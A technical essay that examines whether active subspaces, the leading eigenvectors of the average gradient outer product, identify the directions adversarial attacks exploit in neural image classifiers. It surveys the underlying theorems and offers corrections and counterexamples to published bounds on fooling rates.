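# Active subspaces as a map of the input directions that adversarial attacks exploit in neural classifiers

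## What an active subspace is, and what it would mean for it to map adversarial directions

An active subspace is a small set of directions in a function's input space along which the function changes more, on average, than it does along the others. Engineers developed the idea for computer simulations with many uncertain inputs, where the output often depends on only a few combinations of those inputs. A neural network that classifies images is also a function of many inputs, and small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make it return a wrong label. Such changes have to alter the network's output a lot while altering the image only a little, so it is reasonable to ask whether attacks use the directions in which the network is most sensitive on average.

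### Classifiers and adversarial perturbations

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is the list of its n pixel values, and returns a label. A neural classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and returns the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training lowers a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. The input gradient of a score or a loss f, written ∇f(x), is the vector of its partial derivatives with respect to the pixel values. It points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise.

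*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the decision boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs where the difference between their logits, F = fᵢ − fⱼ, is zero. To move an input out of class i, an attacker has to reduce F to zero for at least one other class j. If F were linear, the shortest path to the boundary would run directly against the gradient and have length F(x)/‖∇F(x)‖. For a real network, this ratio, called the margin, is only a first-order estimate of the distance, because the gradient changes as the input moves.

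An adversarial perturbation is a small vector v, chosen so that the classifier gives x + v a different label from the original input x. Its size is most often measured by the L2 norm or the L∞ norm. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of v, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces attacks of this kind on linear spam filters back to at least 2004, and reports that in 2013 two groups independently found that gradient optimisation produces them for neural networks. These gradient-based attacks are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model completely and can compute its gradients. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, while projected gradient descent takes many and brings the input back within the permitted distance of x after each one.

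All of these compute a new perturbation for each input. A universal perturbation is a single fixed v that changes the labels the network assigns to many different inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) requires that the norm of v stay below a limit ξ and that v change the label of a randomly drawn image with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper sets ξ to 10 in the L∞ norm and 2,000 in the L2 norm, for images whose average norms are about 250 and 50,000 respectively. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose label changes, including any that the network had misclassified and the perturbation corrects.

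### The gradient matrix and its eigenvectors

Take a differentiable function f and a probability distribution over its inputs. At each input, multiply the gradient by its own transpose, which gives an n × n matrix, and average these matrices:

C = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ]

This is the gradient matrix. It is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so it has n perpendicular eigenvectors of unit length, w₁ to wₙ, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ ≥ 0. The active subspace of dimension r is the span of the first r eigenvectors.

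What the eigenvalues measure follows in one line, which Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active Subspace Methods in Theory and Practice*, give as their first lemma. Since Cwᵢ = λᵢwᵢ and wᵢ has length one,

λᵢ = wᵢᵀCwᵢ = wᵢᵀ E[∇f ∇fᵀ] wᵢ = E[(∇fᵀwᵢ)²].

The quantity in the last bracket is the slope of f in the direction wᵢ, so each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope of f along its eigenvector. An eigenvalue of zero means f is flat along that direction at every point in the distribution's support. The sum of the first r eigenvalues is the mean squared length of the part of the gradient in the active subspace, and the sum of the remaining eigenvalues is the mean squared length of the part outside it.

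Active subspaces are linked to attacks through the first-order approximation f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀv. The squared change in f, averaged over inputs, is approximately vᵀCv. Among all vectors of L2 length δ, this is largest for v = δw₁, where it equals δ²λ₁. To first order, the leading eigenvector therefore gives the direction of the single fixed perturbation of a given L2 length that changes f most in mean square. If the L∞ norm is limited instead, the vector that maximises vᵀCv lies at a corner of a cube and is generally not an eigenvector.

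A ridge function applies a curve to one linear combination of its inputs. Constantine and colleagues use the example f(x₁, x₂) = exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂). A step of 0.1 from the origin raises f from 1 to 1.0725 along x₁ and to 1.0305 along x₂, but f does not change along (0.3, −0.7), because 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ stays constant in that direction. Every gradient of f points the same way, so C has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and one gradient taken anywhere is enough to find the active direction.

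Some functions have no active subspace. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (Constantine and Diaz, 2015) gives the example f(x) = ‖x‖², the squared distance from the origin, with inputs spread uniformly over a cube centred there. The gradient is 2x, so it points in different directions at different inputs. If the cube runs from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, C is 4/3 times the identity matrix. All its eigenvalues are equal, so no direction ranks above any other.

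### Where the method came from

The term "active subspace" comes from Russi (2010), *Uncertainty Quantification with Experimental Data and Complex System Models*, a doctoral thesis in mechanical engineering at Berkeley. Russi wanted fast approximations of slow simulations, including a methane combustion model with about a hundred uncertain parameters and a cellular calcium model with 34. Fitting a quadratic in 60 variables takes at least 1,891 simulation runs, one for each coefficient. If the output depends on only five directions, finding them and fitting the quadratic within them takes 381 runs by Russi's count, even when each gradient requires 61 separate runs. Russi computed gradients at scattered points, stacked them as the rows of a matrix, and kept its leading singular vectors. These are the leading eigenvectors of C, with the average over the distribution replaced by an average over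 the sampled points.

Constantine and colleagues adopted the name and developed a theory, with bounds on the error from treating the function as constant along directions outside the active subspace. Engineers soon began using the method. Constantine and Diaz list applications to aircraft shapes, scramjets, lithium-ion batteries and the spread of Ebola, in models with 5 to 100 input parameters. An image classifier has many more inputs, with 784 for even a small black-and-white image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels on a side.

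The matrix itself is older than the name. Statisticians met it in regression, where the function is unknown and the data are noisy observations of it. Samarov studied such averages of derivatives in *Exploring Regression Structure Using Nonparametric Functional Estimation*, and Constantine, Zaharatos and Campanelli (2014), in *Discovering an Active Subspace in a Single-Diode Solar Cell Model*, acknowledge the debt. The usual assumption in that work is that the response is some function of a few linear combinations of the inputs, plus noise. Under it, as *Learning gradients on manifolds* (2010) explains, the eigenvectors of C with non-zero eigenvalues span exactly the combinations that matter. Trivedi, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *A Consistent Estimator of the Expected Gradient Outerproduct*, use the matrix to find the directions most relevant to predicting the output. (Later work on how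 networks learn features calls it the average gradient outer product, or AGOP.)

Moving from regression to a trained classifier changes two things. First, the network is a known function, so backpropagation can compute its gradients, which no longer have to be estimated from noisy data. Second, a good classifier should change its output along directions that are relevant to predicting the label, so high sensitivity along a direction does not by itself establish vulnerability to small changes, although the two overlap. For example, the leading eigenvectors of a network that classifies digits may well contain the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8, and an attacker who must stay within a small norm cannot use a perturbation that has to redraw the digit.

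### A linear example, and why this is not principal component analysis

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, brought the method to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, and they explain it with a function of two variables: f(x) = x₁ − x₂ − 1, with x uniform on the unit square. The gradient is (1, −1) everywhere, so

C = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]].

The eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The leading eigenvector is (1, −1)/√2, and the slope of f along it is √2, whose square equals the leading eigenvalue, consistent with the identity. A step of length 0.3 in this direction raises f by about 0.42 at every point of the square, while a step of any length along (1, 1)/√2 leaves f unchanged.

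Cui and colleagues compare that flat direction with the result of principal component analysis, the standard way of finding the directions in which a data set varies most. They take the leading eigenvector of E[xxᵀ], here the matrix with 1/3 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it, and obtain (1, 1)/√2. Moving along the data's leading direction therefore leaves f unchanged, and the data alone don't reveal which direction changes it.

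The conclusion is right, but the example makes it look a little stronger than it should. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean of the data first, as Cui and colleagues assume when they define it. Their square is centred at (1/2, 1/2), and this offset from the origin produces the direction (1, 1). With the mean removed, the covariance matrix is the identity divided by 12, so the variance is the same in every direction. Russi had made this version of the point in 2010. He showed that for inputs spread uniformly over a cube, principal component analysis gives no preferred direction, while the same analysis applied to the gradients finds the active subspace. The analysis of the gradients, however, must keep the mean. The gradient of a linear function is constant, so subtracting its mean would leave a covariance of zero and lose the only direction along which the function changes.

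The example also shows how the fooling rate can depend on the sign of a step and on how far the points lie from the boundary, although Cui and colleagues do not use it for this. Suppose the label is the sign of f. On the unit square f is negative everywhere except at the corner (1, 0), where it is zero, so practically every point has the same label. A step of length 0.3 along (1, −1)/√2 raises f by the same amount everywhere, but only points with x₁ − x₂ above about 0.58 cross the boundary. These points form a triangle in the corner that covers 9 percent of the square, so the fooling rate is 9 percent, and no other perturbation of that length does better. The same step in the opposite direction, along (−1, 1)/√2, has a fooling rate of zero. C does not determine which of the two directions to use, because it is an average of squares and its eigenvectors have no preferred sign.

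### The function differentiated and the inputs averaged over

For a simulation with one output, f is given. A classifier offers several candidates, and they do not all give the same matrix.

Cui and colleagues want to measure the fooling rate, but a label jumps from one value to another and has no useful gradient, so they use the squared change in the loss instead. This gives less weight to inputs that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, as the two-class case shows. If F is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other, and p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, then the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −(1 − p)∇F. Each input therefore enters C with weight (1 − p)². An input with p = 0.99 has 1/2,500 the weight of one with p = 0.5 and the same ∇F. The leading eigenvectors of C therefore mostly describe inputs about which the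 network is already unsure or wrong. Inputs it classifies correctly with high confidence, which an attacker has to move furthest, have little effect on them.

A single logit avoids this problem, but a direction that raises every logit by the same amount can have a large eigenvalue and still be useless for an attack, because it changes no label. The difference between two logits is the natural choice, since its gradient at the boundary is perpendicular to the boundary, but ten classes give 45 such differences. In *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct*, Trivedi and Wang (2020) avoid choosing by adding up the gradient matrices of all the class outputs. Their aim is to measure distances between inputs better, and they use class probabilities, which also barely change where the network is confident.

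The distribution over inputs matters as much. In their solar-cell study, Constantine and colleagues point out that the eigenvectors and eigenvalues change with the weighting over inputs. The three common choices for a classifier are the whole data set, the inputs of one class, and random noise around a single input. Averaging within one class is particularly attractive for attacks. On a linear two-class problem, a fixed perturbation pushes every input towards the same side, so it can fool at most half of the inputs when the classes are balanced, whereas the inputs of a single class all need to move the same way.

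Averaging over a data set or a class gives a shared active subspace, and averaging over noisy copies of one input gives a local one. The fast gradient sign method uses a single gradient, with no averaging. These can give very different results. Suppose a classifier labels inputs by whether ‖x‖² exceeds some threshold. Its decision boundary is a sphere, so the shortest path to the boundary from any input x₀ other than the origin runs along x₀ itself, inwards or outwards. The single gradient of ‖x‖² at x₀ lies along the same line. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around x₀, the gradient matrix is 4(x₀x₀ᵀ + σ²I). Its leading eigenvector is again the direction of x₀, with eigenvalue 4(‖x₀‖² + σ²), and every other eigenvalue is 4σ². The local active subspace therefore also identifies the right direction, but less distinctly as the noise grows. The shared active subspace, as calculated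 above, identifies no direction, because the shortest path differs from input to input and no direction stands out in the average.

A real network can show the same dependence on the amount of noise. Ji, Ren and Law (2019), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace*, differentiated the output for the predicted digit and averaged over Gaussian noise around one handwritten digit at a time. On their example image, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the eigenvalues indicated one active direction when the noise had a standard deviation of 20 or 30, and two when it was 50. The dimension of a classifier's active subspace means little unless the function being differentiated and the input distribution are also specified.

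### Three questions

Whether an active subspace maps the directions that attacks exploit depends on three questions, and their answers could differ for the same network.

The leading eigenvectors have large eigenvalues, so f has a large mean squared change along them. Whether they also change labels depends on how far the inputs lie from the decision boundary and on whether the same sign of the perturbation pushes enough of them across it. We can test this by adding an eigenvector to the inputs at a fixed length, with each sign, and comparing its fooling rate with those of a random vector and the best universal perturbation of the same length.

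An eigenvector may work well as an attack and still be one of many directions that do, so we also need to ask whether the eigenvectors contain most of the perturbations that attackers can find. Only the part of a perturbation that changes f has to lie in the subspace, since in the linear example an attacker can add any amount of (1, 1) to a working perturbation and it will still work. There is reason to doubt that a handful of eigenvectors is enough. Around each of 100 test images, Paiton and colleagues looked for the shortest adversarial perturbation, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to fifty. On an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations became visible to the eye only beyond the fiftieth. If the boundary between two classes were flat, the search would end after one, because everything perpendicular to the shortest perturbation runs parallel to the boundary.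 Flat boundaries with nine rival classes would allow at most nine.

A practical number of gradients may not be enough to estimate the eigenvectors of C. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, C has more than 22 billion entries, and a sample of a thousand gradients can reveal at most a thousand directions. The accuracy of the estimate depends mostly on the eigenvalue gap, the difference between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. Where there is no gap, as with ‖x‖² on the cube, each new sample will produce a different leading eigenvector.

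## What the theorems guarantee

C is an average over many inputs, but an attack succeeds or fails on a single input. Theorems that connect the two therefore need further assumptions, mainly about the margins of the inputs and how far the gradient turns within the length of an attack. Here ε is the greatest L2 length the attacker may use.

### From changed labels to an eigenvector

Cui and colleagues look for the one vector v, of length at most ε, that changes the most labels. As described earlier, they put the squared change in the loss c in place of the label change, and then approximate c to first order. Since v is the same for every x, it comes out of the average:

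E[(c(x + v) − c(x))²] ≈ E[(∇c(x)ᵀv)²] = vᵀCv.

Any vector v is a combination a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ of the eigenvectors of C, which are perpendicular and have length one. Therefore vᵀCv = λ₁a₁² + … + λₙaₙ² and ‖v‖² = a₁² + … + aₙ². If ‖v‖ ≤ ε, then vᵀCv is at most λ₁ε², and v = ±εw₁ reaches this bound.

This argument contains two approximations that fail in different ways. The squared change in the loss counts a fall as much as a rise, although a fall moves a correctly classified input away from the boundary. Its mean can also be larger for a perturbation that changes the loss hugely on a few inputs than for one that changes it just enough to alter the labels of many. Suppose every input in a two-class problem has a loss of 0.1, so that a rise of about 0.6 changes its label. A perturbation that raises the loss by 10 on 1 percent of inputs and leaves it unchanged on the rest has a mean squared change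 of 1. A perturbation that raises the loss by 0.9 on every input changes every label, but its mean squared change is 0.81.

The linear prediction uses the gradient at the starting input for the whole step. If the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance moved, the prediction for a step of length ε is wrong by at most Lε²/2 at each input. The root-mean-square change along εw₁ is therefore at least ε√λ₁ − Lε²/2, and no vector of that length can produce more than ε√λ₁ + Lε²/2. With λ₁ = L = 1, a step of 0.1 along the eigenvector produces a change of at least 0.095, while no step of that length can produce more than 0.105. For a step of 2, the lower bound is zero.

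The top eigenvector can point in a direction where even long steps barely change the function. For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂), with standard Gaussian inputs. The slope along x₁ is always 1, while the slope along x₂ is 10 cos(1000x₂), whose mean square is 50, so the top eigenvector points along x₂. But no step along x₂ changes f by more than 0.02, while a step of 0.3 along x₁ changes it by 0.3.

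Cui and colleagues accept that the eigenvector may be a poor attack because the loss is nonlinear. They take a small step along it, recompute C at the shifted inputs, and repeat, trying both signs each time. The eigenvalue argument supports each small step but not their sum.

The same first-order reasoning shows how much weaker an attack becomes when it uses one vector for all inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, consider an attacker who computes a new perturbation for each input. To first order, the loss at x rises by ε times the dual norm of its gradient, which is the gradient's ordinary length for an L2 attack and the sum of the absolute partial derivatives for an L∞ attack. In the L2 case the mean squared rise is therefore ε²E‖∇c‖², which equals ε²(λ₁ + … + λₙ). The best single vector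 gives ε²λ₁. If λ₁ is a tenth of the sum of the eigenvalues, an attacker limited to one vector achieves a tenth of the mean squared effect. An attacker who can choose a different vector for each input, but only from the span of the first r eigenvectors, achieves a fraction (λ₁ + … + λᵣ)/(λ₁ + … + λₙ) of it.

### What an average can hide

Constantine and colleagues prove that if the eigenvalues λᵣ₊₁ to λₙ are all zero, then f has the same value and gradient at any two points of the domain whose components in the active subspace are equal. If f is the difference between two logits, an attacker could remove the part of a successful perturbation that lies outside the active subspace, and the rest would still succeed. But the domain includes only points where the density of inputs is positive. Photographs occupy a very thin part of pixel space, so a perturbed photograph may lie outside the domain,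 where gradients taken at photographs give no guarantee about f.

For eigenvalues that are small but not zero, the theory bounds a mean squared error. Split x into its coordinates y in the active subspace and its remaining coordinates z, and let g(y) be the average of f over all inputs that share the same y. Then

E[(f(x) − g(y))²] ≤ κ(λᵣ₊₁ + … + λₙ).

The proof uses the fact that, for fixed y, f − g averages to zero over z. A Poincaré inequality bounds the mean square of any such function by a constant κ times the mean squared length of its gradient in z. Averaging over y as well turns this mean squared length into the sum of the dropped eigenvalues. *A probabilistic framework for approximating functions in active subspaces* (2018) concludes that the approximation may be poor if the dropped eigenvalues are rather large.

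The constant κ depends on the input distribution and is 1 for standard Gaussian inputs. Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth (2019) point out in *Generalized bounds for active subspaces* that κ can be unbounded. Their main case is independent exponential inputs, where the only usable bound they obtain shrinks more slowly. *A function approximation algorithm using multilevel active subspaces* (2025) lists Gaussian and uniform inputs as the most common settings, but the pixels of photographs follow neither distribution.

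The same paper states that the leading eigenvectors minimise the right-hand side of the bound, not necessarily the error. For the rippled function above, keeping the top eigenvector, x₂, leaves an error equal to the variance of x₁, which is 1. Keeping x₁ instead would leave an error of 0.00005, although the bound for that choice is 50.

Even a tight bound on the mean-square error does not limit the error at the worst input. Suppose κ = 1 and the dropped eigenvalues add up to 0.01. By Chebyshev's inequality, f and g then differ by more than 1 on at most 1 percent of inputs, but the bound does not limit the difference at any single input. An engineer who wants a fast substitute for a simulation can accept such rare errors, but an attacker can search for the inputs that cause them. The average is also taken over unperturbed inputs, while the attack depends on f at x + v, a point the attacker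 chooses and the input distribution may almost never produce.

A small group of inputs can drop out of the leading eigenvectors altogether. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) on 95 percent of inputs and (0, 3) on the other 5 percent. Then

C = 0.95 · diag(1, 0) + 0.05 · diag(0, 9) = diag(0.95, 0.45),

and the top eigenvector is (1, 0). Along it, f does not change at all on the 5 percent, although these are the most fragile inputs. If every input has a score of 0.6, their margin is 0.2 and that of the others is 0.6. An attacker limited to a length of 0.2 gets nothing from the top eigenvector and fools 5 percent of the inputs with the second one. At a length of 0.6 the top eigenvector fools 95 percent, so the better eigenvector depends on ε, which does not appear in C. The imbalance can also go the other way. If the small group's gradient were longer than about 4.4, its eigenvalue would be the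 larger one, and the top eigenvector would miss the 95 percent.

A guarantee for every input needs a matrix that bounds every gradient. Hokanson and Constantine (2019), in *A Lipschitz Matrix for Parameter Reduction in Computational Science*, define one. A matrix B is a Lipschitz matrix for f if

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ ‖B(x₁ − x₂)‖

for every pair of points in the domain. It follows that (∇f(x)ᵀv)² ≤ ‖Bv‖² at every x, whereas vᵀCv is only the average of the left-hand side. If f is a logit difference, no perturbation with ‖Bv‖ < f(x) can bring f(x) to zero. The function max(x₁, 3x₂) has exactly the two gradients of the last example, and its smallest Lipschitz matrix has BᵀB = diag(1, 9). The leading eigenvector is now (0, 1), the direction to which the fragile inputs are sensitive, and it stays the same however rare they are.

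Hokanson and Constantine can compute B exactly for only a few functions. For the rest, they estimate it by solving an optimisation problem over sampled values and gradients, and the estimate bounds only those samples. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, B would have as many entries as C.

### How much of each gradient the leading eigenvectors capture

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, ask when a small subspace contains adversarial perturbations for most inputs. They take a binary classifier that gives the positive label wherever f(x) > 0, and study attacks that turn positive labels negative. They divide each gradient by its own length, η(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, so that every input counts equally. A subspace V is then viable, with parameters α and δ, if

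Prob[‖P η(x)‖ ≥ α] ≥ 1 − δ,

where P projects onto V and the probability runs over the positive inputs. In words, V captures at least a fraction α of the gradient's length on all but a share δ of them.

Their theorem on eigenvectors uses the normalised gradient matrix E[ηηᵀ], whose eigenvalues add up to 1. If the first k eigenvalues add up to s, the span of the first k eigenvectors is viable for every α below √s, with

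δ = (1 − s)/(1 − α²).

To prove this, let Z be the length of the captured part of η(x), and let q be the share of inputs with Z ≥ α. The mean of Z² is s, and Z is never more than 1. Z² is therefore at most 1 for inputs with Z ≥ α and less than α² for the others, so s ≤ α²(1 − q) + q. Solving for q gives the result.

If s = 0.9, the eigenvectors capture at least half of the gradient's length on at least 87 percent of inputs, because 0.1/0.75 is 0.133. If s = 0.5, the figure falls to 33 percent. In the worst case the theorem allows at s = 0.5, a third of the gradients lie wholly inside the subspace and the rest have just under half their length in it. Requiring a smaller fraction of the length does not help much, since δ, the bound on the share of inputs that fall short, is never smaller than 1 − s.

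Dohmatob and colleagues show that a random k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space captures about √(k/n) of the gradient's length, with high probability. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 dimensions, a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions captures about a tenth of the gradient's length, and one with a quarter of them captures about half. The eigenvectors improve on this baseline only to the extent that the eigenvalues are uneven. If all the eigenvalues are equal, then s = k/n and the eigenvectors do no better than a random subspace.

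Dividing by the gradient's length also makes the rare group in the earlier example harder to see. The normalised matrix for that example is diag(0.95, 0.05), so its top eigenvector spans a viable subspace with s = 0.95, and the 5 percent of inputs that the theorem does not cover are the fragile ones.

### From captured gradients to changed labels

Capturing the gradient helps an attacker if moving along it changes the label before the gradient changes direction. Dohmatob and colleagues define the fooling rate of a subspace V as the share of positive inputs that an attacker can move across the decision boundary by adding a vector in V of length at most ε. The attacker may choose a different vector for each input.

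Let p be the length of the projection of ∇f(x) onto V, and move a distance ε within V directly against that projection. If the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, the new value of f is at most f(x) − εp + Lε²/2. As long as ε ≤ p/L, the last term is no larger than εp/2, so f falls by at least εp/2. The label changes if f(x) ≤ εp/2. Dividing by ‖∇f(x)‖ turns this into a condition on the margin, which must be no more than ε/2 times the captured fraction of the gradient. Suppose also that ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ β on all but a share γ of the positive inputs. Then, for ε up to αβ/L,

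fooling rate ≥ Prob[margin ≤ αε/2] − δ − γ.

The limit on ε is necessary. Let the negative region be the disc of radius 1 around the origin, and let the attacker start from (0.5, 1.2) and move only along the first axis. That axis captures 38 percent of the gradient's length at the starting point. But every point the attacker can reach is at least 1.2 from the origin, so no perturbation along that axis reaches the disc, however large it is.

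Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, have gradients that jump, so they have no constant L. For these Dohmatob and colleagues assume instead that the gradient changes by at most θ anywhere within a distance R. Moving ε against the projection then lowers f by at least ε(p − θ), and for ε ≤ R and α > θ/β they obtain

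fooling rate ≥ Prob[margin ≤ (α − θ/β)ε] − δ − γ.

The earlier version of the paper, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), has 1 − θ/(αβ) instead of α − θ/β, making the term too large by a factor of 1/α. A linear classifier shows that the later formula is right. Let f(x) = wᵀx − b with w of length one, so that θ = 0, and let V be a line at 60 degrees to w, so that α = 0.5. A step of length ε along V lowers f by at most ε/2, so only inputs with a margin of ε/2 or less can change label. The later formula gives this limit, while the earlier one gives a limit of ε. Both versions illustrate the theorem with V pointing along w, where α = 1 and the two formulas agree, which may be why the error went unnoticed.

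If s = 0.9, α = 0.5, θ/β = 0.1 and γ = 0, and 80 percent of the positive inputs have margins below 0.4ε, the theorems together guarantee that perturbations within the subspace fool the classifier on at least 67 percent of all positive inputs. With s = 0.5 and everything else the same, the guarantee falls to 13 percent. Large eigenvalues guarantee nothing unless margins are also small, and the bound is weak unless the sum s is close to 1.

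These are all lower bounds, so they don't show how much an attacker could achieve outside V. Dohmatob and colleagues prove an upper bound only for convex f. If V captures at most a fraction a of the gradient's length at every positive input, the fooling rate of V is at most Prob[margin ≤ aε]. A subspace that captures a tenth of the gradient's length therefore needs perturbations about ten times as long as one that captures all of it. The logit difference of a deep network is not convex in general, and as an attacker moves away from the starting point, the gradient may turn toward directions that V captures well or away from them.

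The conditions on the gradient have also been proved for only a few kinds of network. One result covers ReLU networks whose layers, apart from the last, keep their random initial weights. There θ/β shrinks as the layers widen, but the theorem requires widths of at least the order of (log d)^(40M), where M is the number of layers and d the largest width. If the unspecified constant is 1 and the layers are equally wide, a two-layer network would need about 10²¹⁵ units per layer, so the result describes only the limit of extremely wide layers. Another result covers two-layer networks in the lazy regime, in which training barely moves the weights, but it is informative only if θ is smaller than β. Dohmatob and colleagues say they cannot yet extend the theory to fully trained networks, and they leave problems with more than two classes to later work. The fooling rates they measured on trained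 networks did stay above their bounds, but they computed those bounds with θ = 0, as if the gradient never changed. The accuracy of that assumption for trained networks has to be measured.

### One vector with one sign

Even when V is a single line, the definition of a subspace's fooling rate allows the attacker to step forwards on some inputs and backwards on others. A universal perturbation must have the same sign for every input, and C does not determine which sign to use.

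The function f(x) = x₁², with x₁ distributed symmetrically around zero, has gradient (2x₁, 0), so the top eigenvector is (1, 0) and every gradient lies along it. Suppose a classifier separates inputs by whether x₁² exceeds 1, and half of the inputs have x₁ = 1.1 and half have x₁ = −1.1. A step of −0.2 along the eigenvector moves the first half to 0.9, which changes their label, but moves the others to −1.3, further from the boundary. With steps of this length, the fooling rate is 100 percent if the sign can be chosen for each input, but only 50 percent if the same step is applied to all of them.

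This affects a theorem that appears to cover the fixed vector. Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2020), in *Universalization of any adversarial attack using very few test examples*, start from any attack that computes a perturbation A(x) for each input. They scale these perturbations to length one, average their outer products into a matrix M, and take its top eigenvector v, with eigenvalue λ. If A is a step along the gradient, M is the normalised gradient matrix. Their theorem states that, for u = ±(ε/α)v,

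fooling rate of u ≥ fooling rate of A − (1 − λ)/(1 − α²),

where ε is the length of the longest A(x) and α, between 0 and 1, is the attacker's choice. The subtracted term is the δ of Dohmatob and colleagues with k = 1, and it comes from the same argument.

The theorem assumes that if A(x) changes the label of x, so does every perturbation whose component along A(x) is at least as long as A(x). This holds, for instance, when the inputs of one class fill a ball and A(x) leads from inside it to the nearest point on its surface, because everything beyond the tangent plane at that point is outside the ball. It fails when x is outside the ball and A(x) points into it, because a long enough step in that direction comes out on the other side. Kamath and colleagues call the assumption reasonable in a small neighbourhood of x, but they apply it at a distance of ε/α, which for α = 0.5 is twice the length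 of the longest perturbation that A needed for any input.

The proof has a gap because it does not account for the sign of the component of A(x) along v. It shows that, for most inputs, this component has an absolute value of at least α‖A(x)‖, and concludes that both x + (ε/α)v and x − (ε/α)v meet the assumption. The bound guarantees this for only one of the two points, and which one depends on x. A linear classifier with two balanced classes is a counterexample to the theorem for a fixed u. Every A(x) lies along the same line, so λ = 1, and A fools the classifier on every input. The theorem would then give u a fooling rate of 100 percent, but a fixed perturbation fools this classifier on at most half of the inputs.

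The proof does support a weaker guarantee, that the better of the two signs has a fooling rate of at least half the theorem's right-hand side. For each input that the proof covers, either +v or −v fools the classifier, so one of the two signs works on at least half of these inputs. With λ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and an attack A that always succeeds, the guaranteed rate is 43 percent, compared with 87 percent in the published theorem. Averaging within one class can recover some of the difference.

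### Why the mean gradient has to stay in

How far one sign suits all inputs depends on the mean gradient, which C contains but does not show separately. Write μ for E[∇f(x)]. Then

C = Cov(∇f) + μμᵀ,

where Cov is the covariance in the usual sense, computed after subtracting the mean. The leading eigenvalue splits in the same way, into the variance of the slope along w₁ and its squared mean, (μᵀw₁)². If the squared mean makes up all of λ₁, as for a linear function, the slope is the same everywhere and one sign serves every input. For x₁² with symmetric inputs it is zero. The ratio (μᵀw₁)²/λ₁ costs almost nothing to compute once the gradients are available, and it is a useful warning before anyone treats an eigenvector as a universal perturbation.

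Centring the gradients removes μμᵀ, the part that a fixed perturbation exploits. For a linear classifier, nothing remains. A slightly nonlinear classifier can be worse, because the centred matrix then has a clear top eigenvector in the wrong direction. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0.1) on half of the inputs and (1, −0.1) on the other half. C is diag(1, 0.01), and a step along its top eigenvector, (1, 0), changes f by the same amount everywhere. The centred matrix is diag(0, 0.01), and its top eigenvector is (0, 1). A step of the same size along (0, 1) changes f by a tenth as much, with opposite signs on the two halves.

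Dohmatob and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they centre their matrix. They call it a covariance, and in their experiments they subtract the mean direction. Elsewhere they write the uncentred average, which their proof needs because it equates the mean of Z² with a sum of eigenvalues. With centred eigenvalues, the mean of Z² is never smaller than the sum, so the theorem stays true unless they are rescaled to add up to 1. But the centred sum may be close to zero for a classifier that is easy to attack, in which case the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

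### Few gradients per input, many across inputs

A different argument derives low dimension from the number of classes. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, consider a network with K classes and collect the gradients of its K logits at x as the rows of a matrix J(x). They replace the logits by their first-order approximations and ask for the shortest perturbation that lifts the closest rival class k to the level of the correct class y. If m is the gap between the two logits and w = ∇fₖ(x) − ∇f_y(x), the answer is

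v = (m/‖w‖²) w,

a combination of two rows of J(x). For an attack that takes many steps, the gradient of the loss after t steps is J(x + vₜ)ᵀuₜ, where vₜ is the perturbation so far and uₜ contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Each such gradient is a combination of K rows, so it lies in a space of at most K dimensions. For the ImageNet photographs that means at most 1,000 dimensions out of about 150,000. With the cross-entropy loss the entries of uₜ add up to zero, which lowers the limit to K − 1.

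The algebra supports the claim that each step of the optimisation lies in a low-dimensional subspace, but not Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the whole optimisation stays within one. The rows of J(x + vₜ) change as the input moves, so the sum of many steps can leave the subspace that contained the first, unless the gradients stay nearly constant. An attack limited in the L∞ norm usually steps along the signs of the gradient's entries, and the vector of signs generally does not lie in the row space.

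The argument guarantees even less about directions shared across inputs. The classifier that compares ‖x‖² with a threshold has a single useful direction at each input, but together these directions span the whole input space. Constantine and colleagues give a more general version. For a function h(xᵀAx), with A symmetric and h not flat, C has the same null space as A, so C has full rank if A is invertible, although each input supplies only one gradient. In a network with ten classes, each input contributes at most nine logit differences, so 342 inputs could span all 3,072 dimensions of a 32 by 32 colour image. Inputs share an active subspace to the extent that their row spaces overlap, which the number of classes does not determine.

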